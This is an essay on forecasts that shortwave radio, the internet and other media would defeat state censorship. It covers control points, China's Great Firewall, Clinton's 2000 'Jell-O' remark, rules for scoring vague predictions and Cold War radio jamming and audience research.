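# Predictions that new technology would defeat state information control, and how they turned out

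## State information control and why new media were expected to end it

State information control is a government's effort to decide what information people in its territory can get, share and act on. It includes censorship, such as banning a newspaper, as well as propaganda, surveillance, licensing equipment and punishing people for what they say. All governments do some of this, and authoritarian ones depend on it. Since the 1930s, politicians, executives, scholars and activists have predicted that one new medium after another would end it: shortwave radio, fax machines, satellite television, the internet, social media and satellite internet. Some now predict the same of AI assistants, the chatbots and agents built on large language models.

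State control of information has hardly weakened in the meantime. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political freedom, surveys online rights in 72 countries every year. In *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) reported that these rights had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year running. The decline alone does not refute the forecasts. Governments in the countries with the steepest falls over the period (Egypt, Pakistan, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela) tightened control in response to challenges to their rule, so a falling score may partly reflect how hard a government now has to work to keep control. Judging a forecast requires examining what lies between a piece of news and the person who might read it.

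### Five points of control

Suppose a president has announced an election victory, but a reporter in a provincial town has photographs of tally sheets showing a defeat. The government has five chances to stop that evidence from reaching a nurse in the capital who wants to know the result.

A state can start with the source, by having police arrest the reporter or officials close the outlet that would publish the photographs. Venezuela's authorities detained digital journalists around the disputed election of July 2024, as Vesteinsson and Baker record, and Nicaragua's government revoked the .ni web addresses of independent news sites. Reporters who have fled abroad and foreign broadcasters are much harder to silence this way.

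The carrier is whatever moves the news, such as a radio frequency, a cable, a phone network or a website. Jamming means sending noise on a broadcaster's frequency so that listeners cannot make out the programme. Filtering means blocking chosen sites, words or services while the rest of the network keeps working. A shutdown is a deliberate cut of internet or mobile service to a region or a whole country, such as those Iran and Russia imposed in 2026. Delegated censorship means making private companies remove or withhold content under threat of penalty. In China, such companies employ thousands of censors, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*. These methods differ in how much else they disrupt. A filter can hide the tally sheets without affecting online banking, but a full shutdown stops both, which is a reason to keep it short. Kenya's lasted about seven hours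 in June 2024, and Bangladesh restricted mobile internet for 11 days the following month.

Governments can also control the receiving device. They can ban it, tax it, register its owner, or limit it to approved material. Cuba came close to that last option in the early years of the internet. *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas 2003), a study of eight authoritarian and semi-authoritarian countries, describes how the Cuban state treated access as a scarce resource to be allocated centrally and encouraged citizens to use a national network of authorised content. Police can also search a device afterwards. Serbian authorities used Cellebrite's technology to search the devices of journalists and activists during the protests that began in late 2024.

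Even if the photographs get past all this and reach a phone that can display them, the nurse still has to be willing to look, and may prefer a film after a long shift. Forecasters can easily overlook this choice, but Kalathil and Boas considered it. They argued that even with unrestrained access, whether people choose entertainment or international news will largely determine whether mass internet use has any political effect.

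The last point is the reader's ability to pass the news on, or to act on it with others. A nurse who knows about the tally sheets but can tell nobody poses little threat to the president. In at least 57 of the 72 countries in the Freedom House survey, people faced arrest or prison for online expression in the year to May 2025, a record. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, is also used to restrict this ability. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, describes it as a system for preventing protest mobilisation and keeping society stable.

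A new medium tends to weaken control at one or two of these points, most often the carrier. A government that loses control there still has the other points and can spend more on them. So evidence that a signal is hard to block, or that a filter leaks, is not enough to show that the government will lose control overall.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, sorted censorship into three types by how it works on people. Fear threatens punishment. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to get or spread. Flooding distracts people from information or dilutes it. Roberts had already set out these types in 2017, in testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

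Fear, friction and flooding could each limit the spread of the tally sheets. Out of fear, a well-known columnist might delete a draft post about them after remembering a colleague's arrest. Friction might stop the nurse, who taps a link but leaves for dinner when the page hangs. With flooding, someone who searches for the president's name might find screen after screen of cheerful posts about a new bridge. China uses similar methods. Roberts told the Asia Experts Forum, in *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), that the government blocks foreign sites, removes individual posts and reorders search results, and that it aims fear particularly at journalists and high-profile users.

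Frightening everybody would draw attention to the information a state wants to hide. The South China Morning Post, reviewing Roberts's research, reported that users who experienced censorship became more likely to go on posting about the same topic. Friction and flooding avoid some of this problem because they divert people without making the censorship obvious, as Roberts explained to Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*. To a user, a deliberately slowed page looks the same as any other slow page.

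Many of the forecasts rested on the observation that clever users can get round almost any barrier, which is true, but most people don't try to. A survey in *Censored* found that 60% of urban respondents had ever used the internet, and that only 52% of those users knew both that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Only 5% of respondents had ever "jumped the wall". The rest mostly cited inconvenience, not knowing how, or having no reason to, rather than fear. The 5% may be an underestimate, because people may hide a forbidden habit from an interviewer. If it is a share of all respondents, including those who had never used the internet, it also equals about 8% of internet users. Even twice that share would be a small minority, made up of young, politically aware people who understand English.

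Friction works on people who do not care much, but a crisis can make them care, and so can sudden, visible censorship of something they were using. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes new users who crossed the firewall, looked at pictures of pop stars, and quickly moved on to banned websites and political material. A low rate of evasion in normal times is therefore poor evidence of what people will do during a crisis.

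### The dictator's dilemma

If governments have so many ways to respond, why did intelligent people expect them to lose? Much of the answer was economic. George Shultz, in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, a speech given in Paris in 1986 as US secretary of state, argued that the leaders of closed societies faced "an agonizing choice". They could open their societies to the freedoms that technological progress requires, or they could risk falling even further behind the West. This is the dictator's dilemma: a government must either accept a new technology and lose control, or refuse it and decline economically. (Political scientists also use the phrase for a different problem. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, examine Ronald Wintrobe's idea that repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent.)

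The argument needs three premises, and the support for them in Shultz's speech is uneven.

1. *A country needs the technology for growth.* Shultz held that the important scientific ideas of the future would come from accumulating and manipulating databases, so that progress would depend on access to information.
2. *A government cannot have the technology in a controlled form.* Here the speech is thin. Shultz remarked that the incentive to improve information technology was unlikely to come from countries that regard the pen as an instrument of subversion. That may be true of inventing things. It does not touch a government that is content to buy or copy them.
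3. *Uncensored information weakens the government.* Shultz thought Eastern-bloc leaders right to fear for their control over what people "read, watch, hear, and aspire to", and noted that smuggled Western videotapes fetched up to 300 roubles in Moscow.

If all three are true, the government loses whatever it chooses. Shultz even doubted that it had a real choice, but he also called China's reforms "a fascinating test" of whether a once-closed society could open.

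Others made the same case. In July 1984 the CIA circulated an article by Rex Malik, under the heading *The Soviet Information Technology Dilemma*, in which he argued that cheap digital technology posed "a fundamental challenge to the survival of the Soviet system". Kedzie (1995), then a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School, later scored 140 countries from 0 to 16 for the spread of the four main networks that carried email, and compared the scores with Freedom House's democracy ratings for 1993–94. Each extra point on the email scale went with a democracy rating about 5% higher, and email predicted democracy better than income or schooling did.

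Democracy might itself encourage the spread of email, so Kedzie estimated the influence in both directions at once, using literacy and telephone lines to isolate the part of email's spread that democracy had not caused. The estimates showed an effect of email on democracy but no significant effect in the other direction. In a further model, email also raised national income. Kedzie concluded that governments that suppress the new technologies put economic growth at risk.

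I̶t is a serious attempt, but it cannot carry that conclusion.

The method works only if literacy and telephones affect democracy solely through email, but they can favour it in other ways. The data also cover a single moment, before any government had put a mass public online behind a national filter, so they had no bearing on premise 2, that a controlled form of the technology is impossible. Not everyone at the time was so sure that the technology would favour democracy. In *Cyberocracy Is Coming*, Ronfeldt (1992) expected that the outcomes might include new forms of democratic, totalitarian and hybrid government.

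Later events can test each premise separately. If growth needs the technology, governments that refused it should have fallen behind comparable countries that accepted it. *The Information Dilemma* cites Myanmar, whose government blocked communication technology, ruled by repression and eventually had to liberalise. The case is suggestive but hard to interpret, because Myanmar was poor and isolated in many other ways, and the army seized power again in 2021.

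I think premise 2 is the weakest of the three. The claim that no government can have the technology in a controlled form would be false if a country put most of its people online, grew richer and kept its controls working. China, Shultz's own test case, is the obvious country to check. It also matters whether governments with fewer engineers can buy what China built, and some evidently can. Vesteinsson and Baker report leaked documents confirming that a Chinese company exported the technology behind the Great Firewall to other countries, including Myanmar. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) had already observed that many authoritarian governments were choosing to go online, and that the technology could help them govern more effectively.

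Later scholars went further and treated Shultz's either-or choice as a matter of degree. In the models Kerr describes, a ruler picks a level of restriction that balances political risk against economic cost.

The best evidence that uncensored information weakens a government would come from comparing similar groups of people, where an accident of geography or a sudden change in the law gave the information to some and not others. Comparing people who seek out forbidden news with people who do not is unreliable, because the seekers probably disliked the government already. The effect could also go either way, since news from outside can discredit the opposition as well as the ruler. Kalathil and Boas give a similar example from inside the state, where putting government services online may damage a regime by exposing corruption, or may make an honest central government look good for rooting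 it out.

### What forecasters have meant by defeat

In June 1989 Ronald Reagan, five months out of office, said at London's Guildhall that technology would make it "increasingly difficult for the state to control the information its people receive". He added that "the David of the microchip" would bring down "the Goliath of totalitarianism". Kalathil and Boas open their book with the passage and complain that such predictions rarely specify how technology would have the predicted effect. Reagan made two predictions, that information would become harder for states to control and that totalitarianism would fall, and either could come true without the other.

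Forecasters have meant at least three things by the defeat of state information control. A reach claim is a prediction that a medium will bring blocked information to many people, say a tenth of adults every week. A control claim is a prediction that the government will lose control, so that most adults regularly get what it tries to block and keep getting it for years. A regime claim is a prediction that the medium will bring down or liberalise the government. Reagan's first sentence is a vague control claim, and the line about Goliath is a regime claim.

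Each claim depends on the five points in a different way. Reach depends on the carrier, the device and the reader's willingness to look. A medium can reach readers without threatening the government if its audience is a minority or has no safe way to organise. Loss of control is much harder to bring about, because friction has to stop working on the many people who were never very curious. The fall of a government depends on people acting together, and also on soldiers, prices, rivals within the ruling party and other things that no medium supplies.

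A government can also fall without having lost control of the network. In July 2024, Bangladesh's government restricted mobile internet for 11 days and blocked many social media platforms, and in August a student-led uprising overthrew it. The restrictions showed that the government could switch off much of the internet, and it would take careful research to establish how much the internet contributed to the uprising. The government's fall therefore doesn't by itself confirm predictions that the internet would "defeat" the Bangladeshi state, though anyone who made them could claim it as a success.

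## How to score a prediction that gives no date or number

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) uses two examples to explain why it is hard to learn from the record of long-range forecasts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and it was a little too high. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 can't be reliably checked, because "wide access" might mean thousands of users or billions, and the date it came true would differ by decades depending on the reading.

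Most predictions about state information control give no date or number. Reagan did not say when the totalitarian "Goliath" would fall, or what would count as "increasingly difficult."

### The rules

The fairest remedy is to supply the missing dates and numbers in advance and apply the same ones to everybody. Many predictions also need splitting into reach, control and regime claims, for which the exact thresholds are:

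- A reach claim is true if at least 10% of adults use the medium every week to get information their government tries to block.
- A control claim is true if most adults regularly get such information, for five years running.
- A regime claim is true if the government falls or liberalises and sound research credits the medium with a measurable part in that.

A claim is partly true if it meets its threshold in only some of the countries it covers, or only for a time (for example, two years of lost control instead of five). A claim that narrowly misses its threshold is false, so an audience of 8% does not make a reach claim partly true. A claim is impossible to judge if it is only that something "might" happen, if it rests on a comparison with a world that never existed, or if it depends on an audience that nobody measured. A regime claim is also impossible to judge if the government fell but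 no sound research has examined the medium's role.

A prediction without a date is scored after ten years, and again after twenty-five in case it was right but early. Muehlhauser notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert judgement used both horizons, among others. If the speaker names no country, the test cases before 1991 are the Soviet Union and East Germany. Afterwards they are China and Iran. Russia is added from 2012, when it began keeping a national blacklist of websites.

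### Clinton's speech of 8 March 2000

The most quoted prediction about the internet and censorship comes from a speech in which President Clinton urged Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization (Clinton, 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). Clinton said China had been trying to crack down on the internet, wished it good luck, and drew laughter by adding, "That's sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall."

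In the rest of the speech, Clinton was more careful, saying that WTO membership would not create a free society in China "overnight" or guarantee that China would choose political reform. He also applied the dictator's dilemma to the opening of China's market. The speech contains at least five separate predictions.

| What Clinton predicted | Kind of claim | By March 2010 | By March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
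| More than 20 million Chinese internet addresses in 2000 | Growth of the medium | True | True |
| Liberty will spread "by cell phone and cable modem" | Reach | False | Impossible to judge |
| Controlling the internet is like nailing Jell-O to a wall | Control | False | False |
| Economic innovation and political empowerment go together | Regime | False | False |
| Joining the WTO will improve China more than rejection would | Comparison with an untried policy | Impossible to judge | Impossible to judge |

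The only forecast with both a date and a number came true. Clinton spoke of "addresses" but apparently meant internet users, since the 9 million he gave as the current total matches estimates of users at the time. China's official count passed 22 million users by the end of the year.

The line about liberty is vague, but its nearest testable meaning is that phones and the internet would bring many Chinese people information their government blocks. Roberts's survey, in which 5% of urban respondents had ever bypassed the Great Firewall, is strong evidence against that. Because the question covered any past use, the result also limits how many of them could have been doing so weekly in 2010. The survey is too old to show whether the prediction held in 2025, which depends on how many people now use VPNs, and estimates vary widely.

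The Jell-O prediction fails by a much wider margin. It counts as correct only if most adults regularly get blocked information, and 40% of respondents in the same urban survey had never used the internet. Even a large rise in VPN use since then would leave the share well short of a majority.

Clinton's boldest claim was that in a knowledge economy, innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand". One clear counterexample refutes "inevitably", and China is one. It grew much richer and built some of the world's largest internet companies, while Freedom House kept rating it "Not Free". By June 2004 Reuters was reporting that 61 people were in jail there for criticising the government online, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Orwellian Internet*. A defender could use a weaker definition of empowerment. Clinton's own example was Shenyang, where residents had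 gained a limited vote in local elections, although the party still chose the candidates. The claim might be true by that standard, but it would no longer predict much.

The hedges in Clinton's speech apply to WTO membership, and he attached none to the Jell-O line. *What Did Bill Clinton Say about China's WTO Entry?*, a 2020 post on a trade-law blog, reprinted the whole text to show that it was "much more nuanced than the cherry-picked quotes suggest". That is fair for trade, but the blogger concedes that Clinton got the internet wrong. Clinton had been just as blunt at Davos, where he said of Chinese internet users, "They will not be denied access", according to RCR Wireless' *D.C. NOTES*.

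One argument in the speech would be hard to test under any scoring rules. Clinton said that China's crackdown "just proves how real these changes are". If a crackdown is evidence that the internet is weakening state control, and the absence of a crackdown would be too, then nothing the Chinese government did could count against the prediction.

These scores do not settle whether American engagement with China failed, since a president could be wrong about the internet and still have good reasons to sign a trade deal. China Books Review (2025) describes the belief that commerce would liberalise China as central to US policy for over thirty years. Others think this simplifies the history. Johnston (2021), in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*, identifies the idea that engagement was designed to liberalise or even democratise China as one of the claims behind the story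 that engagement failed. MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019) accepts that China did not become a liberal democracy but calls it misleading to judge a policy with many aims by that result alone.

### Sceptics and cautious optimists

One of Clinton's critics at the time, the former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staffer Ellen Bork, argued that Beijing saw digital networks as a way to monitor and ultimately control people, according to RCR Wireless' *D.C. Notes*. Bork set out her evidence in the Washington Examiner's *Dot-Commies*. In the early 1990s China had begun the Golden Projects, a network-building programme meant partly to restore central control that economic reform had loosened. Bork quoted the internet expert Peter Lovelock, who said senior leaders expected the networks to make them present in every administrative trouble spot without leaving Beijing. Smaller internet providers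 depended on state-owned networks, and special police units monitored users. If a story in the Washington Examiner's *Who Lost China's Internet?* is right, the concern with surveillance dated from the network's construction. Before work went any further, engineers in China pressed a foreign specialist to assure them that they would be able to monitor users.

Bork concluded that Beijing had the Jell-O "securely nailed to the wall" and that WTO membership would not change that. Read as a forecast that China would keep control, this was correct after both ten and twenty-five years. But Bork also predicted, when fewer than 1% of Chinese people were online, that very few would get online "anytime soon". That was false, since about a third of the population was online by 2010. Clinton was right about the spread of the internet but wrong about control.

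Collections of failed predictions are biased toward lines that are funny or later looked foolish. People still repeat Clinton's "nail Jell-O to the wall", but hardly anyone quotes his correct figure or Bork's mistake. A hit rate based on famous quotations would mostly measure what people enjoy repeating, so the sample has to include sceptics and cautious optimists from the same years, scored by the same thresholds.

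Much of the cautious writing is impossible to score. In *Cyber Censors*, written a few months after Clinton's speech and before the book with Boas, Kalathil (2000) argued that both camps' views were too simple. Kalathil wrote that entrepreneurs "might very well eventually" help to open up China, but that outwitting its government "could" prove frustrating. Neither statement can be scored, because no outcome would prove it false. The article was still a better guide than most of the bold ones, because it described how the state would use licences and favours to make internet companies censor themselves. A finance chief at the Chinese portal Sohu had already admitted that the site was "very much self-censoring".

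The columnist George Will made a bold prediction in 2001, when he wrote that technologies that let information into a country made totalitarianism "impossible" and perhaps made tyranny "difficult". He was writing about China, and as a claim about the regime this is false at both readings, although a defender could reply that China was no longer totalitarian. The Nation quoted the column to attack it and countered that new media would not change China in "simple and predictable forms", a sensible claim that no event could have proved wrong.

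A sceptic's success also deserves less credit than an optimist's. Most governments survive most decades, so someone who predicts little change will usually be right. Muehlhauser argues more generally that a forecaster's score means little without some idea of how hard the questions were.

### How others have scored futurists

Other people have had to decide what to do with vague forecasts, and their choices made a large difference to the results.

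In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right, or 7%, although admirers had claimed 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu left out predictions that something "may" happen, and gave no percentage to John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler because their forecasts were mostly too vague. Luu thinks futurists earn their reputations partly by counting only their hits, since 20 successes can sound impressive to someone who doesn't know there were 500 predictions.

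Arb Research, a small firm, got much higher figures the same year for three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) called their records not great but not terrible. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, searched them for predictions, and marked each one as correct, as incorrect, or as ambiguous or a near miss. Among predictions reaching at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

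Those rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu objects that a near miss is still a miss. Counting all of these cases as failures would lower Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. The right figures under Luu's rule lie between these and the original rates, since some of the cases were ambiguous. Luu also found that Arb had marked as right a prediction that something "may well" happen. The difficulty of the predictions matters at least as much. Of Heinlein's 17 hard predictions with a clear outcome, one came true.

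The score can also depend on how graders' marks are combined. When volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, about 12% of all their marks were "true". Luu calculates that if each prediction instead gets the average of its marks, only three of the 105 count as true.

Arb usually gave an undated prediction the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. That is reasonable for someone like Clarke, who made hundreds of predictions, but it doesn't work for politicians. Clinton's only dated forecast about the internet in the March 2000 speech covered the rest of that year, so this method would have given his Jell-O line less than ten months to come true.

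Scorers should keep "partly true" as a separate mark, and say so if they count it as "true". In 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, marked ten of its 2025 predictions and recorded two hits, five partials and three misses. Its success rate was 20%, or 70% if partials count as hits.

### Where the thresholds could be disputed

All these thresholds are judgement calls. The 10% weekly audience for a reach claim excludes people who hear forbidden news second-hand and the many users who see a post before a censor deletes it. If they counted, Clinton's reach claim might well be true even by 2010. Halving the threshold to 5% would not be enough, because Roberts's 5% is the share who had bypassed the firewall at least once, and the threshold requires weekly use.

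Requiring a majority for a control claim is harder to defend, because a government could be in serious trouble once a tenth of its people regularly read what it tried to hide, if that tenth included enough students, officers and journalists. With the threshold at a tenth, the Jell-O line would still be false in 2010 but impossible to judge in 2025. Another option is to compare a country with its own past. Clinton recalled a China where almost everyone read newspapers published by the government. Compared with that, internet users had gained a great deal by 2010, so the Jell-O line would be partly true. But nearly every new medium gives people something they did not have before, so hardly any control claim could fail this test.

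If claims about regimes did not need supporting research, Bangladesh's 2024 uprising would count as a success for the internet on timing alone. The change would not help Clinton's prediction, because China did not liberalise. A longer deadline might help it. With a deadline of thirty years, the shortest horizon in Karnofsky's figures, his speech could not be scored until March 2030.

The choice of countries may bias the results more than any other choice. The Soviet Union and East Germany both collapsed, which favours anyone who predicted in the 1980s that a government would fall but didn't name one. China, Iran and Russia are on the later list because their governments kept trying to control information and survived, which counts against anyone who made the same prediction in the 1990s. Adding Tunisia and Egypt, whose rulers fell in 2011, could change the score of some later predictions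 about regimes from false to partly true, if sound research finds that the medium contributed.

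## Shortwave radio against jamming

Shortwave radio let governments and exiles speak to people in another country without smuggling anything across the border. Its backers spent two decades measuring who was listening, so predictions about it are easier to check than most such predictions.

A medium-wave (AM) signal covers a few hundred miles at best. Shortwave goes much further because the ionosphere, a region of electrically charged air high above the weather, bends it back towards the ground. The Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a report on a 2004 conference of broadcasters, historians and former communist officials, describes how a programme from a transmitter on Spain's Costa Brava could bounce off the ionosphere above Wrocław, in Poland, and come down in Moscow. A signal can travel thousands of kilometres in several such hops, although reception varies with the hour,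 the season and solar activity.

The listener needs only a cheap receiver. It transmits no request and keeps no record, and the station cannot tell who has tuned in.

### Hopes and doubts before the Cold War

In *Radio*, the German writer Rudolf Arnheim (1936) celebrated "the overleaping of frontiers". A state could stop a book, a film or a letter at the border, he wrote, but wireless "passes all customs-officers". He expected governments to lose the ability to hide from one country what the rest of the world was discussing, and noted that attempts to jam foreign stations or forbid people to hear them had mostly failed so far. But he also warned that long-distance listening was still largely for people who could afford a good set and understood foreign languages, and that most people borrow their opinions from others, whatever facts they hear.

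Other writers of the 1930s were more pessimistic about the same signals. The American bulletin *Education by radio* reported that many people saw the powerful new stations along Europe's frontiers as "pure monuments to fear". Grandin (1939), in *The Political Use of the Radio*, agreed that broadcasts crossed borders closed to newspapers, but found relations between nations "becoming more embittered". In October 1945, Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* that people had once expected radio to promote international understanding, but it had become "a means of insulating one nation from another".

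Orwell made this claim in passing, in an essay about nuclear weapons, and offered no evidence for it, but it fitted the Soviet Union well. Gehlbach explains in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* that most households there could get only one station, which reached them by wire. A wired loudspeaker has no tuning dial, so its owner could not look for other stations. The research Gehlbach discusses also links a stronger state signal to more arrests under Stalin.

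### How jamming worked and why it cost so much

Soviet engineers began jamming the Voice of America (VOA), the US government's station, in February 1948, and the BBC two months later. The United States added two stations staffed largely by exiles, Radio Free Europe in 1950 for the Soviet satellite states and Radio Liberty in 1953 for the Soviet Union. The CIA secretly funded both until 1971. Radio Liberty was the main target, and its jamming continued until November 1988. Jamming of the VOA and the BBC varied with diplomatic relations. It stopped in 1963, resumed when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, stopped again in 1973, resumed in August 1980 and ended in 1987.

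In a city, a local transmitter sends noise along the ground on the station's frequency. The noise is strong and steady but fades out within a few dozen kilometres, so each large town needs its own transmitters. To cover the countryside, engineers use powerful, distant transmitters and bounce the noise off the ionosphere, as the broadcaster does with the programme. This works less well because the noise and the programme take different paths through the sky, and the noise does not always reach the same places. In the early evening, the sky west of a Russian village is still sunlit and can reflect a fairly high frequency from Western Europe. The sky to the east is already dark, and noise sent from there on the same frequency may pass through it into space. Villagers could therefore often hear broadcasts that were drowned out in Moscow.

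Lehtoranta's *Jamming, or deliberate interference against radio broadcasting stations* describes several kinds of jamming noise: a harsh roar that monitors called "diesel", a distorted version of the Soviet music and news station Mayak, and a babble that engineers made by mixing many Soviet announcers' voices. By the 1980s the Moscow department responsible for jamming had an estimated 2,500 to 3,000 transmitters and at least 5,000 staff. The Hoover Institution's report puts the number of jamming transmitters at about 3,000, compared with about 150 Western transmitters.

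The imbalance arises mostly because a government needs a local jamming transmitter in each city for every frequency a station uses. In a hypothetical case where a station sends one programme on ten frequencies, a government that wants to jam it in eighty cities needs 800 transmitters. If the station adds one transmitter on an eleventh frequency, the government needs eighty more. According to Parta's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007), the Soviet Union spent considerably more on jamming Western broadcasts than the West spent on making them. Jamming also disrupted reception in neighbouring countries. Lehtoranta cites measurements in Helsinki in April 1988, when jamming made over a third of the main shortwave broadcasting bands useless for almost any station.

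Governments also used cheaper methods alongside jamming. Soviet factories left the shortest wavelengths off most domestic radios, which gave the jammers fewer frequencies to cover. In Poland in the early 1950s, courts often sentenced people caught listening to Radio Free Europe to months of hard labour, and sometimes to two years. Romania's secret police created a unit called "Ether" in 1980 to watch listeners in every municipality, and it eventually investigated even people who might only intend to listen. Soviet law did not forbid listening, at least according to the 2004 conference's account of Latvia. It punished people for passing on what they had heard, which is the last of the five points of control.

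Jamming could also frighten people. Some of the sounds were so repetitive that a neighbour or policeman could recognise them through a wall, so the noise could reveal that someone was listening even though the receiver kept no record. The Hungarian historian Istvan Rev told the conference that the noise reminded listeners of the authorities' presence even behind closed doors. Rev argued that when Budapest's jammers shut down on the second day of the 1956 revolution, the sudden quiet may have helped convince Hungarians that Western soldiers were coming.

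### Counting a hidden audience

Until 1970 Radio Liberty's staff knew their Soviet listeners mainly through letters and anecdotes. In a 1962 letter quoted in R. Eugene Parta's *Under the Radar*, the communications scholar Wilbur Schramm had warned the station that 95% of sophisticated research methods were closed to it. Parta, who came to direct the audience research, and his colleagues turned to the Soviet citizens they could reach, those travelling in the West. They collected more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990.

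Travellers were a poor sample of the country because they were better educated and more urban than average, and acceptable enough to the authorities to get an exit visa. The researchers used a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to correct for this. In outline, such a simulation groups people by traits like age, sex, education and region, estimates how much each group listens, and weights the groups by their share of the population. This corrects for having too few older village women among the travellers, for example, but not for any difference between the village women who travelled and those who stayed at home.

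Parta estimates that Western stations together reached about 25% of Soviet adults in an average week from 1978 to 1990. The VOA reached about 15% for most of that time, the BBC and Radio Liberty between 5% and 10% each, and Germany's Deutsche Welle 2% to 5%. By 1989 the combined weekly audience was over 50 million people. The typical listener was a man aged 30 to 50 who lived in a city and had at least a secondary education. Communist Party members listened about as much as everyone else.

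Soviet researchers' own secret surveys found in the 1970s that more than half of the urban population listened to foreign radio fairly regularly. After the Soviet collapse, polls inside Russia suggested that 30% to 40% of adults had listened at some time during the Cold War. Parta (2007) wrote in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that the later work required "no major reassessments".

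The checks support the weekly estimate, but only roughly. The Soviet surveys covered six urban centres, and the later polls asked whether people had ever listened, at a time when saying yes had become respectable. If a quarter of adults listened every week for over a decade, one might also expect more than 30% to 40% to remember ever listening. People may have forgotten, or the weekly figure may be somewhat high. Even if it is twice the true figure, the audience would still pass the 10% mark for a reach claim.

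A harder objection is that many people listened for the music. In the Soviet surveys, 69% of the audience tuned in for music programmes and 45% for international news. Parta's travellers ranked news far above entertainment, but he concedes that they were probably more political than the average citizen, and that the young people who liked the music could rarely travel. If only the 45% count, about 11% of Soviet adults used Western radio for foreign news each week, which is still a pass, but a narrow one.

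Poland's figures are higher but inconsistent. The official polling centre, which reported in secret to the party, put Radio Free Europe's audience at 48% of adults in 1980 and 53% in 1981. Under martial law, it reported 16% for 1983 and "recalculated" the 1980 figure as 15%. Military researchers surveying conscripts found that 51% listened in 1983. The Polish historian Lechoslaw Gawlikowski, a former deputy director of Radio Free Europe's Polish service, concluded that the pollsters had lowered the numbers to suit their superiors.

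### What the noise did to listening

When jamming of the VOA and the BBC resumed in August 1980, it reduced how much people heard more than it reduced the number of listeners. In an early-1980s sample, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before, and people also listened for shorter periods. By 1984 weekly reach had returned to its 1980 level, but listeners were hearing fewer programmes.

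After jamming ended, Radio Liberty's weekly reach rose from 10% of adults in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989. The biggest jumps came in Moscow and Leningrad, where jamming had been heaviest. According to Parta's *Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* (2007), the station's reach rose from 12% to 22% of urban adults between 1987 and 1989, but only from 6% to 9% of rural adults. Villagers had a clearer signal under jamming, but Radio Liberty made its programmes for educated city people, who put up with the noise to hear them.

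Most of Radio Liberty's new listeners, however, came from other Western stations. The total audience for Western stations grew only slightly, so Radio Liberty's rise from 10% to 16.8% overstates how many people jamming had kept away from foreign news altogether. But the average listener tuned in to Western stations more often, about 3.4 times a week in 1989 compared with 2.2 in 1980.

Jamming reduced listening by making it more difficult. Keen listeners moved the aerial, tried another frequency or waited until later in the evening, while the rest gave up sooner. A more interesting Soviet press may have reduced listening by as much. Between 1985 and 1986, with jamming unchanged, weekly reach for all Western stations fell from 25.6% to 18.9% as the Soviet press became livelier under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness.

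### Did radio help to end Soviet rule?

The stations' founders left more aims than forecasts. The closest thing to a prediction is probably the name "Radio Liberation", under which Radio Liberty went on the air. Its first broadcast, in March 1953, listed objectives that included overthrowing the Soviet regime, though its staff said they had no recipe for doing so. American planners also talked of "rollback" in the early 1950s. Paul Henze, a former policy adviser at Radio Free Europe, remembered that station as "jerry-built" and an experiment, and one of Radio Free Europe's principles was to avoid promising imminent liberation.

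Many witnesses credit the stations with a part in the fall of communist rule. Václav Havel, the dissident who became Czech president, called their influence "great and profound". Markus Wolf, East Germany's spymaster, rated Radio Free Europe the most effective Western means of influencing people in the East. According to the Hoover Institution, Boris Yeltsin decreed after the failed coup of August 1991 that Radio Liberty could open a permanent Moscow bureau, citing its role in informing citizens. The foreword to Semelin's *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (2015) says that a member of Poland's Central Committee confided in 1971 that all his colleagues listened to Radio Free Europe's news every day. Archives confirm that Polish leaders received daily transcripts.

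Some of these people had reason to be generous in judging the broadcasts' influence, and so did the researchers, several of whom had worked for the stations. Communist governments had no such motive when they paid for thousands of jammers. Their spending is good evidence that they feared the broadcasts, though weaker evidence that the fear was justified.

Comparisons of listeners with non-listeners do not settle whether Western broadcasts changed opinions. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, 22% of Western radio listeners approved of the action, compared with 70% of non-listeners. But nearly 80% of the urban Soviet citizens whom Parta's team classed as "liberal" used Western radio, so the audience leaned towards people who were already critical. In *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, Parta (2007) accepts that before glasnost the broadcasts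 may have done little more than reinforce the views of existing critics, and that "real change came from within".

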